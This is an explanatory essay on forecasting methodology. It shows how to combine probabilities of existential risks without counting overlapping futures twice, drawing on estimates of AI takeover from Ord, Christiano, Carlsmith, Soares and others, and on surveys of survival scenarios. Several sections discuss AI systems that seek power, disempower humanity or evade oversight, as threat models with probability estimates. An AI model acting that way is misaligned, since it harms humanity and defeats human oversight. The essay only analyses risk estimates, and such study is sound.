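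One online summary of the book also gets the proportions wrong, describing engineered pandemics, AI, and the "other" and "unforeseen" categories as each about 100 times as risky as any other source. That is true only of AI. The estimates for engineered pandemics and the "unforeseen" category, both 1 in 30, are about 33 times the estimate for nuclear war, and the estimate for the "other" category, 1 in 50, is 20 times the nuclear war estimate.

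Ord writes that his estimate of 1 in 6 allows for people taking the risks more seriously as the risks grow, and that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

Finally, the entries don't show how much total risk would fall if each danger were removed. Aird records Ord's guess that if climate change stopped being an issue, total risk would fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, although the direct entry for climate change is only 0.1%. (Ord could have meant 0.1% to 1% *of* the total, which would be at most 0.17 points, but Aird doubts this because Ord called the effect bigger than the direct risk.) The gap is larger for war between great powers. According to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord thinks such wars effectively add more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century. The entry for nuclear war is only 0.1%, so most of that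 point must lie under other headings, for instance in futures where a war leads to reckless work on AI or on biological weapons. Adding a separate line for great-power war would therefore count those futures twice.

### Paul Christiano's three figures

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, published his answers to several versions of the question of how likely AI is to turn out very badly. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete. He gave three main figures:

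- *An AI takeover: 22%.* Systems that humans build take over in 15%. In the other 7%, those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, which eventually do.
- *Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.* A takeover is responsible in 11%, and something else, such as a more destructive war, in 9%.
- *Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.* This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

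The three figures add up to 88%, but nobody should add them. Out of 100 futures, Christiano's figures imply this distribution:

| What happens | Futures | Takeover | Most die | Future damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, most humans die | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Takeover, most humans survive | 11 | 11 | – | 11 |
| No takeover, most humans die | 9 | – | 9 | 9 |
| Damaged in some other way | 15 | – | – | 15 |
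| None of these | 54 | – | – | – |
| Sum | 100 | 22 | 20 | 46 |

The first row counts toward all three figures and the next two rows count toward two each, so adding the three figures counts 42 futures too many (22 + 11 + 9). The items inside the 46% can be added because Christiano defined each one to exclude those before it. The 9% covers only deaths without a takeover, and the 15% covers only other kinds of damage. This is the ordered-list method described earlier.

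Readers had already confused the figures with one another. One commenter, whose own estimate was 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. The 46% made their estimates look much closer, but Christiano had not necessarily changed his mind. A figure near 20% matches his estimate for takeover, or for most humans dying, and the commenter was comparing it with an estimate for every kind of irreversible damage.

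One flaw raised in the comments is that Christiano put a ten-year limit on the deaths but didn't state one for takeovers. Dividing 11% by 22% therefore gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and leaves out later deaths. If the probability of a takeover that kills most people after that were 3%, as one commenter supposed, the chance that a takeover ever kills most people would be 14/22, or 64%. Christiano replied to a similar question that nearly all of his probability of takeover falls within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

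A second flaw affects the total more. When Christiano added up the 46%, he labeled the 9% "additional extinction probability", but in his breakdown of deaths it is the probability that *most* humans die, by which he meant more than half. He acknowledged that he had assumed the two were about equal and had been imprecise. But the survivors of a war that killed 60% of humanity might well recover, and then the war would not count as irreversible damage. If a third of the 9% came from catastrophes followed by recovery, the total would be 43%.

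Another reader objected to dividing the future into good outcomes and irreversible damage, because an immortal dictator might use AI to rule for a thousand years before things improved. That future is neither good nor irreversibly damaged, but the table's last row groups it with the futures that go well.

Christiano asked readers not to take the numbers too literally. He wrote that he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same question on different days, and that only the 15% had much to do with his work. He also assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. Without any such effort, he would raise the 15% to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent possibility.

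Even so, the nested figures help show where people disagree. In a later podcast interview, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put the total at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A commenter on Christiano's post worked out that extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's total. The corresponding share for Christiano is at most 20/46, or 43%, and probably lower, because most people dying isn't extinction and powerful AI may arrive too late to kill anyone by 2050. Buterin's total is about a quarter of Christiano's, but he seems to think that a catastrophe, if one happened, would be much more likely to kill everyone quickly.

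Someone else replied to Christiano with a breakdown of 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome, and 33% for "???", meaning an outcome that fits none of the categories. These sum to 124% because doom includes takeover, and to 100% without the takeover figure. The numbers follow from setting aside a third of all futures as unclassifiable, giving 10% of the rest to catastrophic misuse, and splitting what remains 40 to 60 between takeover and success. Since the unclassifiable third could go well or badly, this forecaster's probability of doom is a range from 31% to 64%. Most published breakdowns hide such uncertainty by classifying every future as good or bad.

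### Carlsmith's chain and the risk from AI as a whole

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report in 2021 that estimates a single route to catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. His route has six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and all of them must happen by 2070. Several people reviewed the report and substituted their own figures. They included Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The figures for Soares are the quick ones he gives in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

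| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 95% |
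| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

In the table, Lifland's product is almost six times Carlsmith's. Most of the difference comes from two steps: how hard it is to build safe versions, and how likely the damage is to grow into a complete loss of control. They agree about when such systems will arrive.

Carlsmith's 5% covers only part of the risk from AI, the scenarios in which all six conditions hold. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios in which an AI seeks power but one of the conditions doesn't hold, for instance because researchers build dangerous systems out of curiosity rather than in response to strong incentives. The 5% also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient AI. He later raised his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI to more than 10%.

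Lifland put the chain at 30% and any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at 35% to 40%. The difference of 5 to 10 points is what misuse and all the other routes add to the total. It understates the probability that those routes occur, unless Lifland thought that they and the chain exclude each other. If they were independent of the chain, they would need a probability of about 7% to 14% to add that much, because the chain would also produce a catastrophe in 30% of the futures where they occur.

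Earlier estimates can cause the same confusion when they appear side by side in a table headed "risk from AI". James Fodor responded to Ord's 10% for AI with an estimate of 0.05%, which is 200 times lower, but Aird notes that Fodor considered only one pathway and left out misuse and competition between powerful AI systems, among other things. Rohin Shah's figure of about 5% also covers only part of the risk, that of AI working against humans. The 10% that Christiano gave in 2019 is the amount by which failure to align AI lowers the expected value of the future, not the probability of a catastrophe, and he called it "kind of a random number".

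### Soares's objection to long chains

The 5% might also be wrong as an estimate of the chain itself. Soares argues that splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to give an answer that is much too low, because people like to look reasonably uncertain about each step and so choose probabilities not far from 50%. With *n* steps, the product then tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith got about 5% from both a six-step and a three-step version of his argument. Soares found it suspicious that this is close to 4.4%, the geometric mean of 1.6% and 12.5%.

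Splitting the same outcome into six steps instead of three gives the same product if each probability is correctly conditional on the earlier steps. But the later probabilities may have to be very high, because if several steps have already happened, something is probably making the remaining ones likely too.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that pessimists are right about AI in general. If they are right, each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if they are wrong, each has a 40% chance. Judged by itself, each step has a 51% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.8%. The true probability that all six happen is 15%, almost all of it from futures in which the pessimists are right. Once five steps have happened, the sixth has a 92% chance, so a forecaster who answers 70% to be cautious is far too optimistic.

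Soares offered his own numbers as evidence that splitting a scenario into more steps lowers his estimates too. For the three-step version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that his quick answers for the six-step version of the same scenario would give a lower total, and they did, at 69%. He thought the true figure was higher than either, partly because some catastrophes would not meet one of Carlsmith's conditions.

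Carlsmith had tried to guard against biased wording by also stating the argument positively, so that people judged the chance that each condition would fail. Soares thought this didn't help, because humanity still survived if any one condition failed. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance of failing, humanity would have a 98% chance of survival. He proposed a chain of conditions for survival instead. Humanity might need all three of at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival, while being just as cautious as the person who gets 5% for catastrophe.

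Carlsmith answered that some claims do have many parts and should come out very low, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought that three steps were close to the minimum for the argument about AI, and that some of the uncertainties, such as how hard alignment is and when powerful AI will arrive, have little to do with each other. He also objected that survival doesn't strictly need all three of Soares's conditions, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem in ten years. But he had been considering whether to raise his probability for the fifth step, because AI is more likely to take over in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage.

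The drift toward 50% in separate yes-or-no judgments gives Soares some support. If a forecaster really believes each of six steps is 90% likely, the chance of all six is 53%. If each answer is instead a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on that belief and 20% on 50%, every step falls to 82% and the chance of all six falls to 30%. Lifland also worried that Carlsmith's chain makes readers think about whether one particular AI system will disempower humanity, when the world is safe only if nobody deploys such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoided it would be only 60%.

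The same drift makes the totals from long lists of *alternative* routes too high, as the calculation with ten routes of 1% showed, so a forecaster can't avoid it by switching from a chain to a list. Another forecaster defended chains in the discussion of Carlsmith's report, arguing that people usually overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen and that going through the necessary steps corrects for this. That may be true of wars and coups, where forecasters can look up how often crises escalate, but nobody has similar records for AI takeovers. Soares's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it doesn't show that 77% is closer to the truth. One check is to build a chain for catastrophe and another for survival, and see how far apart their implied probabilities of catastrophe are.

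### Five barriers to an AI catastrophe

In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, and broke the question down into five barriers, any of which would be enough to prevent the catastrophe:

| Barrier | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
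|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training methods make them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods succeed instead | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Each figure is conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 2.6%. The reviewer originally gave the last barrier a 70% chance of failing, which made the product 2.3%, and raised that estimate after learning that powerful AI models could probably run on a personal computer.

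This is the kind of estimate that Soares had warned about. Multiplying five probabilities of 50% would give 3.1%, very close to the reviewer's answer, although the reviewer's individual probabilities aren't close to 50%. The reviewer considered the effect of uncertainty at each stage but drew the opposite lesson, that near-certainty of doom requires near-certainty at every step. Even if each barrier has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is only 59%.

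The arithmetic is right, but the estimate for the third barrier looks doubtful. The reviewer gives better alignment methods a 70% chance of success in the futures where ordinary training has failed, the same chance ordinary training had to begin with. That failure would be evidence that alignment is hard, which should make the better methods less likely to work too. The reviewer may have judged them so promising that 70% already allows for this. If not, and their chance of failure were 60% instead of 30%, the result would double to 5.2%. The estimate for the fourth barrier is also less precise than it looks. Elsewhere in the review, the reviewer puts its chance of working at "around coinflip odds", which would give 3.2% with the third barrier unchanged.

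The reviewer calls the 2.6% "my p(doom)", but defines it as the chance that *misaligned* AI kills or disempowers everyone. A separate estimate of about 8% covers other ways in which AI could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future. The total for AI would be about 8% if the two overlapped completely, and about 10.6% if they are disjoint, as the words "other ways" suggest. If they are disjoint, the 2.6% leaves out about three quarters of the reviewer's estimate of the risk from AI.

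## How to build a breakdown and test it for overlap

A forecaster can avoid most of the errors described so far by settling the definitions first, estimating the overlaps explicitly, and checking the result against a total estimated separately. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the event and the period.
2. Estimate the total directly, before listing any routes.
3. List the routes and estimate how likely each one is to occur.
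4. Choose an assignment rule for futures that contain several routes.
5. Estimate the overlap of each pair of routes, and calculate the total.
6. Reserve a residual for everything the list leaves out.
7. Compare the calculated total with the direct one.
8. Revise both until they agree.

### The event and a first total

The first step is to define the event, because the list of routes depends on it. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war and pandemics easily justify efforts to prevent them, but that it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction. A forecaster who lists routes before defining the event may estimate the probability of extinction for one route and of mass death for another.

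In the example below, a catastrophe is any disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the period ends in 2100. The threshold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It also makes overlap easy to picture, since two such disasters could happen in one century.

A forecaster should estimate the total probability directly before listing pathways, because a list draws attention to whatever is on it. Sometimes the total can be estimated from a track record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used only the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in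 a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would be about 10%.

These limits cover natural dangers that nobody has identified, which no list of routes can do. They are also a good check on a forecaster's estimates. If the entries for asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases imply a 1% chance of extinction per century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, they exceed even the weaker limit.

No such record exists for engineered viruses or advanced AI, so the forecaster in the example must use judgment. The tournament's superforecasters gave this event a median probability of about 9%, and the experts gave it 20%. The forecaster settles on 12% and writes it down.

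### The routes and a rule for shared futures

The forecaster lists three routes: war at 6%, pandemic at 5% and AI takeover at 10%. Each figure is the probability that the route occurs and kills at least a tenth of humanity, whatever else happens. The figures sum to 21%.

Some futures contain more than one of these disasters, so the forecaster needs a rule for assigning each future to a single route. One option is to use the route that occurs first. This works well when the disasters have clear dates, but some don't. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* notes that a catastrophe might involve a single decisive event, several simultaneous events or a chain of events. If the events are simultaneous, none of them comes first, and a chain may begin with an event too minor to list as a route, such as a border incident.

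The forecaster can also assign each future to its *decisive cause*, the route without which the catastrophe would not have happened. People ordinarily assign blame in a similar way. But, like removal effects, this rule can assign a shared future to several routes or to none, so the forecaster needs a second rule for such cases.

A *fixed priority* is the easiest rule to apply. The forecaster ranks the routes once and counts any future that contains more than one route under the highest-ranked of them. The forecaster doesn't have to work out dates or causes, but the ranking is arbitrary and can greatly change each route's share of the total.

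### Estimating the overlaps

To estimate an overlap, the forecaster can suppose that one route has occurred and ask how likely the other then is. In the example, the forecaster thinks a quarter of the futures with a catastrophic war also contain a catastrophic pandemic. War has a probability of 6%, so the overlap is 25% × 6%, or 1.5%. The forecaster also thinks takeover occurs in a third of the war futures, for an overlap of 2%, and in half of the pandemic futures, for an overlap of 2.5%. All three routes occur in 0.5% of futures.

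A forecaster can check the overlap by asking the same question in the other direction. If a pandemic occurs in 5% of futures, and both war and a pandemic occur in 1.5%, then 30% of the pandemic futures must contain a war. A forecaster who instead says 10% implies an overlap of 0.5%, and has to change one of the two answers.

Inclusion-exclusion then gives the total for the three routes:

21% − (1.5% + 2% + 2.5%) + 0.5% = 15.5%

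If the forecaster had assumed the three routes were independent, the total would have been 19.6%. Without an estimate of how often all three occur together, the forecaster could still have used the pairwise overlaps to place the total between 15% and 16.5%.

It helps to write out every combination, here for 1,000 futures:

| Routes that occur | Futures |
|---|---|
| War only | 30 |
| Pandemic only | 15 |
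| Takeover only | 60 |
| War and pandemic | 10 |
| War and takeover | 15 |
| Pandemic and takeover | 20 |
| All three | 5 |
| None of them | 845 |

A negative number in such a table means that the estimates are inconsistent. For example, if the forecaster had put each pairwise overlap at 3% and kept the overlap of all three pathways at 0.5%, "pandemic only" would have come to −5 futures. Each overlap looks reasonable by itself, so the forecaster might not have noticed the problem without the table.

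The same counts give the shares under any assignment rule, though for the first-to-occur rule the forecaster also has to say which route comes first in the 50 shared futures. The table below uses a hypothetical split in which war comes first in 20 of those futures, the pandemic in 11 and takeover in 19.

| | War | Pandemic | Takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence, with no rule | 6% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
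| Priority: takeover, pandemic, war | 3% | 2.5% | 10% | 15.5% |
| Priority: war, pandemic, takeover | 6% | 3.5% | 6% | 15.5% |
| First to occur | 5% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 15.5% |
| Removal effect | 3% | 1.5% | 6% | 10.5% |

Takeover's share is 10% when it has top priority and 6% when it has the lowest, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same in both cases. A reader who sees only the shares might conclude from the first that takeover is more than three times as dangerous as war, or from the second that the two are equally dangerous.

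The route with the lowest priority gets only the futures in which it alone occurs. Its share therefore equals its removal effect, provided that removing it leaves the other routes unchanged. That may not be true. Suppose the AI released the virus in 12 of the 20 futures with a pandemic and a takeover but no war. Preventing the takeover would also prevent those pandemics, so the removal effect of takeover would be 7.2 points instead of 6.

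A forecaster with a long list of pathways can estimate the joint probability of only the pairs that seem most closely linked, then use Hunter's method to get an upper limit on the total probability from those estimates.

### The residual and the comparison

The forecaster can add the residual without correcting for overlap, since it excludes every future already counted. It includes dangers nobody has thought of and combinations of events that would each fall short of the catastrophe threshold alone. If a war and a famine each kill 6% of humanity within the same five years, the combined deaths reach the threshold.

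The forecaster sets the residual at 1.5%, which raises the calculated total to 17%. The residual is probably the least reliable figure in the breakdown, because people who look at an incomplete list tend to underestimate what is missing, as the experiments with car faults showed. The forecaster can test it by having a colleague write a list without seeing the first. If the colleague names routes that fit under none of the three headings, and the forecaster thinks they deserve 2% between them, then 1.5% was too low, because the residual has to cover those routes and any that both people missed.

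The forecaster can compare the calculated total of 17% with the direct estimate of 12%. Without the correction for overlap, the routes and the residual would have summed to 22.5%, which is 10.5 points above the direct estimate. Overlap explains 5.5 of those points, and the other 5 come from an inconsistency between the forecaster's judgments.

The forecaster should look for the reason the totals disagree, which may lie in the pathway entries or in the 12% estimate. Scaling every entry down until the total is 12% would only hide the disagreement. Suppose that 2 of the 10 percentage points for takeover turn out to be futures in which AI seizes control but kills far less than a tenth of humanity, so they don't meet the definition of the event. If those futures also contain no catastrophic war or pandemic, removing them lowers takeover to 8% and the calculated total to 15%. Suppose the forecaster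 also realizes that the 12% came from thinking mainly about war and disease, and raises it to 15%.

The final breakdown is takeover 8%, pandemic 2.5%, war 3% and other causes 1.5% when takeover has priority over pandemic, and pandemic over war. The forecaster should publish the event, period, priority rule and overlaps with it, so that readers can recalculate the shares under a different rule.

### Questions that reveal hidden overlap

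The forecaster in the example knew which routes to compare. In a real list, the overlap may be less obvious, and four questions can help find it.

Two pathways overlap if the same story fits under both. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine robotics companies that become self-sufficient and come into armed conflict with governments. One company releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with, but negotiations fail and most of humanity dies. A forecaster could count this story as a war, a pandemic or an AI disaster.

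Real studies have the same ambiguity. A team at the research organization RAND examined how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, as one member recounts in Scientific American. Any future in which AI caused extinction in one of these ways would fit two headings on most lists. To test a list, a forecaster could write a dozen short stories and ask two people to assign each one to a heading. The assignment rule needs more work wherever they disagree.

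*Does one assumption affect several numbers?* The forecaster can check by reversing an assumption and estimating every entry again. Suppose a long slowdown in AI progress would lower the probability of takeover from 10% to 2%, and of pandemics from 5% to 3% because fewer people would have AI help designing viruses. If the slowdown has a 50% chance, the probabilities without it must be 18% and 7% to average out to the original 10% and 5%. If nothing else links the two routes, both occur in 0.66% of futures, slightly more than the 0.5% expected if they were independent. An overlap of 2.5% would need a stronger link, such as AI systems that use viruses as weapons.

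*Does one route cause another?* If a war that kills a tenth of humanity leads to a takeover that kills another tenth, that future falls under both routes. If the war kills far fewer people but drives governments to deploy an unsafe AI that takes over, only the takeover counts as a catastrophe, so there is no overlap to subtract, even though preventing the war would have prevented the takeover. The forecaster should discuss such a war as something that raises the risk of takeover, without giving it a separate entry.

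*Would a single measure reduce several risks?* A yes is a reason to look for futures that fall under more than one entry, but it doesn't show that there are any. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would hinder terrorists and also an AI that planned to take over with a virus, so it might lower two entries. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilization that deals well with lesser catastrophes will be better placed to respond to threats of extinction. Such resilience could lower every entry on a list even if none of them overlapped.

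### Decision trees that keep the classes apart

A forecaster can also avoid overlap by choosing headings that exclude one another. Few lists of AI risks do this. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing classifications, found that many are meant to be comprehensive and let a risk fall into several categories, while others are concise but leave risks out. A tree of yes-or-no questions, like the event trees engineers use, can cover every outcome without overlap.

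Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built such a tree for harm that AI technology does to a whole society. Its questions concern who is accountable and what they intended:

| Question about the AI technology | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for it? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
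| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to a sixth type, weaponization by a state. Critch and Russell's example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. An earlier classification had no category for such events because it assumed that each AI system's creators had a single intention. The first question helps prevent that kind of gap.

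Asking the questions in order assigns each harm to only one type. If AI causes 100 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, and no unified group is accountable in 40 of them, the later questions divide only the other 60. The probabilities of the six types must then add up to the total probability of catastrophe, as long as each future contains only one such harm. A future in which a stock-trading accident ruins the economy and a government later attacks its citizens with drones contains two harms of different types. The tree classifies each harm correctly, but a forecaster still has to decide which type to count that future under.

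Critch and Russell warn that an exhaustive classification can be useless. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm without overlap but give no insight. They chose to classify by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

But every choice of questions leaves out something that another user needs. An engineered virus could escape from a research project (type 2) or come from terrorists (type 5) or an army (type 6). Someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines would have to collect pieces of the answer from several types, and a virologist would find it hard to estimate the probability of any one type.

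Although the types are disjoint, they share causes. Critch and Russell point out that when developers don't care about the consequences, harms that are bigger or worse than expected also become more likely. So the forecaster's errors in estimating different types may be correlated.

Some cases also fall under odd headings. Critch and Russell mention that executives of AI companies signed a statement calling for work to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If one of these companies caused a disaster despite serious efforts to prevent it, the disaster would fall under "willful indifference" in the tree, because the company would have expected a substantial risk without intending harm.

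Critch and Tsimerman use a similar tree for *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. They use a fixed-priority rule, putting a case that fits several categories into the earliest one. Omnicide can happen only once, so this tree doesn't have the problem of several harms in one future.

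Even this rule can be hard to apply. In the story of the robotics companies, governments use military force before anyone releases the pathogen, and states come before institutions in the order. Critch and Tsimerman still place the story under institutions. They also count an omnicide as intentional if someone meant to kill only some of the victims, so another reader could reasonably place it under states. The order also affects the probabilities. AI comes last, so its category would receive only the omnicides that fit no earlier category, which is the smallest share any order could give it.

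### Estimating from both ends

A forecaster can also break down the ways in which humanity might *survive*. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
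- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that would destroy humanity.

They consider a period of a few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They calculate the probability of destruction as the review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does, by multiplying the chances that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed.

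| Chance that each story succeeds | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

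The stories can overlap, since humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues explain why this doesn't matter using the example of a castaway whom two companies might each send a boat to rescue. To calculate the chance of rescue, one needs only the chance that the first company sends a boat and the chance that the second does if the first doesn't. If both boats arrive, one could argue about which company saved the castaway, but the answer wouldn't affect the calculation.

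Two of the paper's calculations need correcting. For someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success, the probability of destruction ranges from about 32% to 81%, not from 24% as the paper states, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The pessimist also considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does, but the paper applies this ratio to survival, which they consider 34.4% and 99.99% likely respectively, a difference of a factor of about three.

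Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment or oversight must succeed in more than 75% of the remaining futures to keep the risk below 5%. They think that much confidence is hard to justify.

In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung replied that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. For example, there might be many powerful AI systems, none aligned or under human control, that keep one another from taking over. Humanity would survive, but not because of alignment or oversight in the usual sense. If the list leaves out some ways of surviving, the method overestimates the risk.

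A list of ways in which AI could *destroy* humanity has the opposite weakness, since leaving some out makes the risk look too low. The RAND study, for example, covered only nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these. Dung therefore proposes using both methods, with this kind of list giving the lower bound and the other method the upper bound.

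The logic is sound. Every future without any of the listed survival stories is either one in which AI destroys humanity or one that the list failed to anticipate:

chance that every survival story fails = risk from AI + chance of anything the list left out

chance that some destruction story happens = risk from AI − chance of destruction in ways the list left out

If every probability in the calculation is correct, the first figure is an upper bound on the risk and the second is a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is 30% and their upper bound is 20%, at least one of the probabilities used to calculate them must be wrong.

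Dung argues that adding an "other" category to either list doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. This is also a fair objection to the residual in the worked example, but it seems too strong. A forecaster can judge how often similar lists have missed something important without knowing what this one has missed, much as we can use the record of human survival to put a limit on the risk from unknown natural dangers. Such a judgment will be rough, and a pair of bounds has the advantage of not requiring it.

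In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be strange if the friend stayed away for an unlisted reason. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of civilizations surviving superintelligent AI.

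They are also willing to add a fifth story, in which many AI systems keep one another in check. If this story has a 20% chance of success once the other four have failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to their figure of 5%. If it has a 50% chance, the 6.25% falls to 3.1%.

The upper bound depends just as much on the chances that the listed stories succeed. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. A moderate optimist who accepted this and raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 80% would reduce the upper bound from 6.25% to 2.5%. But Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some obstacles to alignment are also obstacles to oversight. If oversight fails in 80% of the futures where alignment has failed, instead of 50%, the bound rises from 6.25% to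 10%.

Overconfidence can push the upper bound below the true risk. If someone gives each of the four stories a 70% chance when 50% is correct, they calculate an upper bound of 0.8%. Even if a fifth story would save humanity in 20% of the remaining futures, the true risk would be 5%, about six times as high.

The lower bound fails if the destruction stories overlap and the forecaster simply adds their probabilities. Dung adds them only after making each one conditional, as in the ordered lists described earlier. In the worked example, suppose all the original figures were correct, including the residual, so that the true total was 17%. Counting each shared future once gives 15.5% for the three named routes, which is a valid lower bound. The plain sum is 21%, which is not a lower bound because it is higher than the true total.

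Using conditional probabilities doesn't prevent errors in the bounds if those probabilities are biased. Suppose each of a forecaster's answers is a weighted average of 50% and the correct figure, with a tenth of the weight on 50%. The three routes, taken in order and made conditional, then give a "lower bound" of 27% instead of 15.5%. For the pessimist, the same bias reduces the upper bound from 65.6% to 54.7%. One bias can therefore make the lower bound too high and the upper bound too low. If the bounds cross, the forecaster will notice the problem, but bounds that don't cross may still be wrong.

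The two bounds must also refer to the same event and period, and come from the same person. Carlsmith's original 5% for a takeover by 2070 is just below the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but this doesn't show that the risk lies between them, because the first figure covers about half a century and the second a few thousand years. Lifland's 30% for the same chain is far above 6.25%, but this shows only that his views differ from the moderate optimist's.
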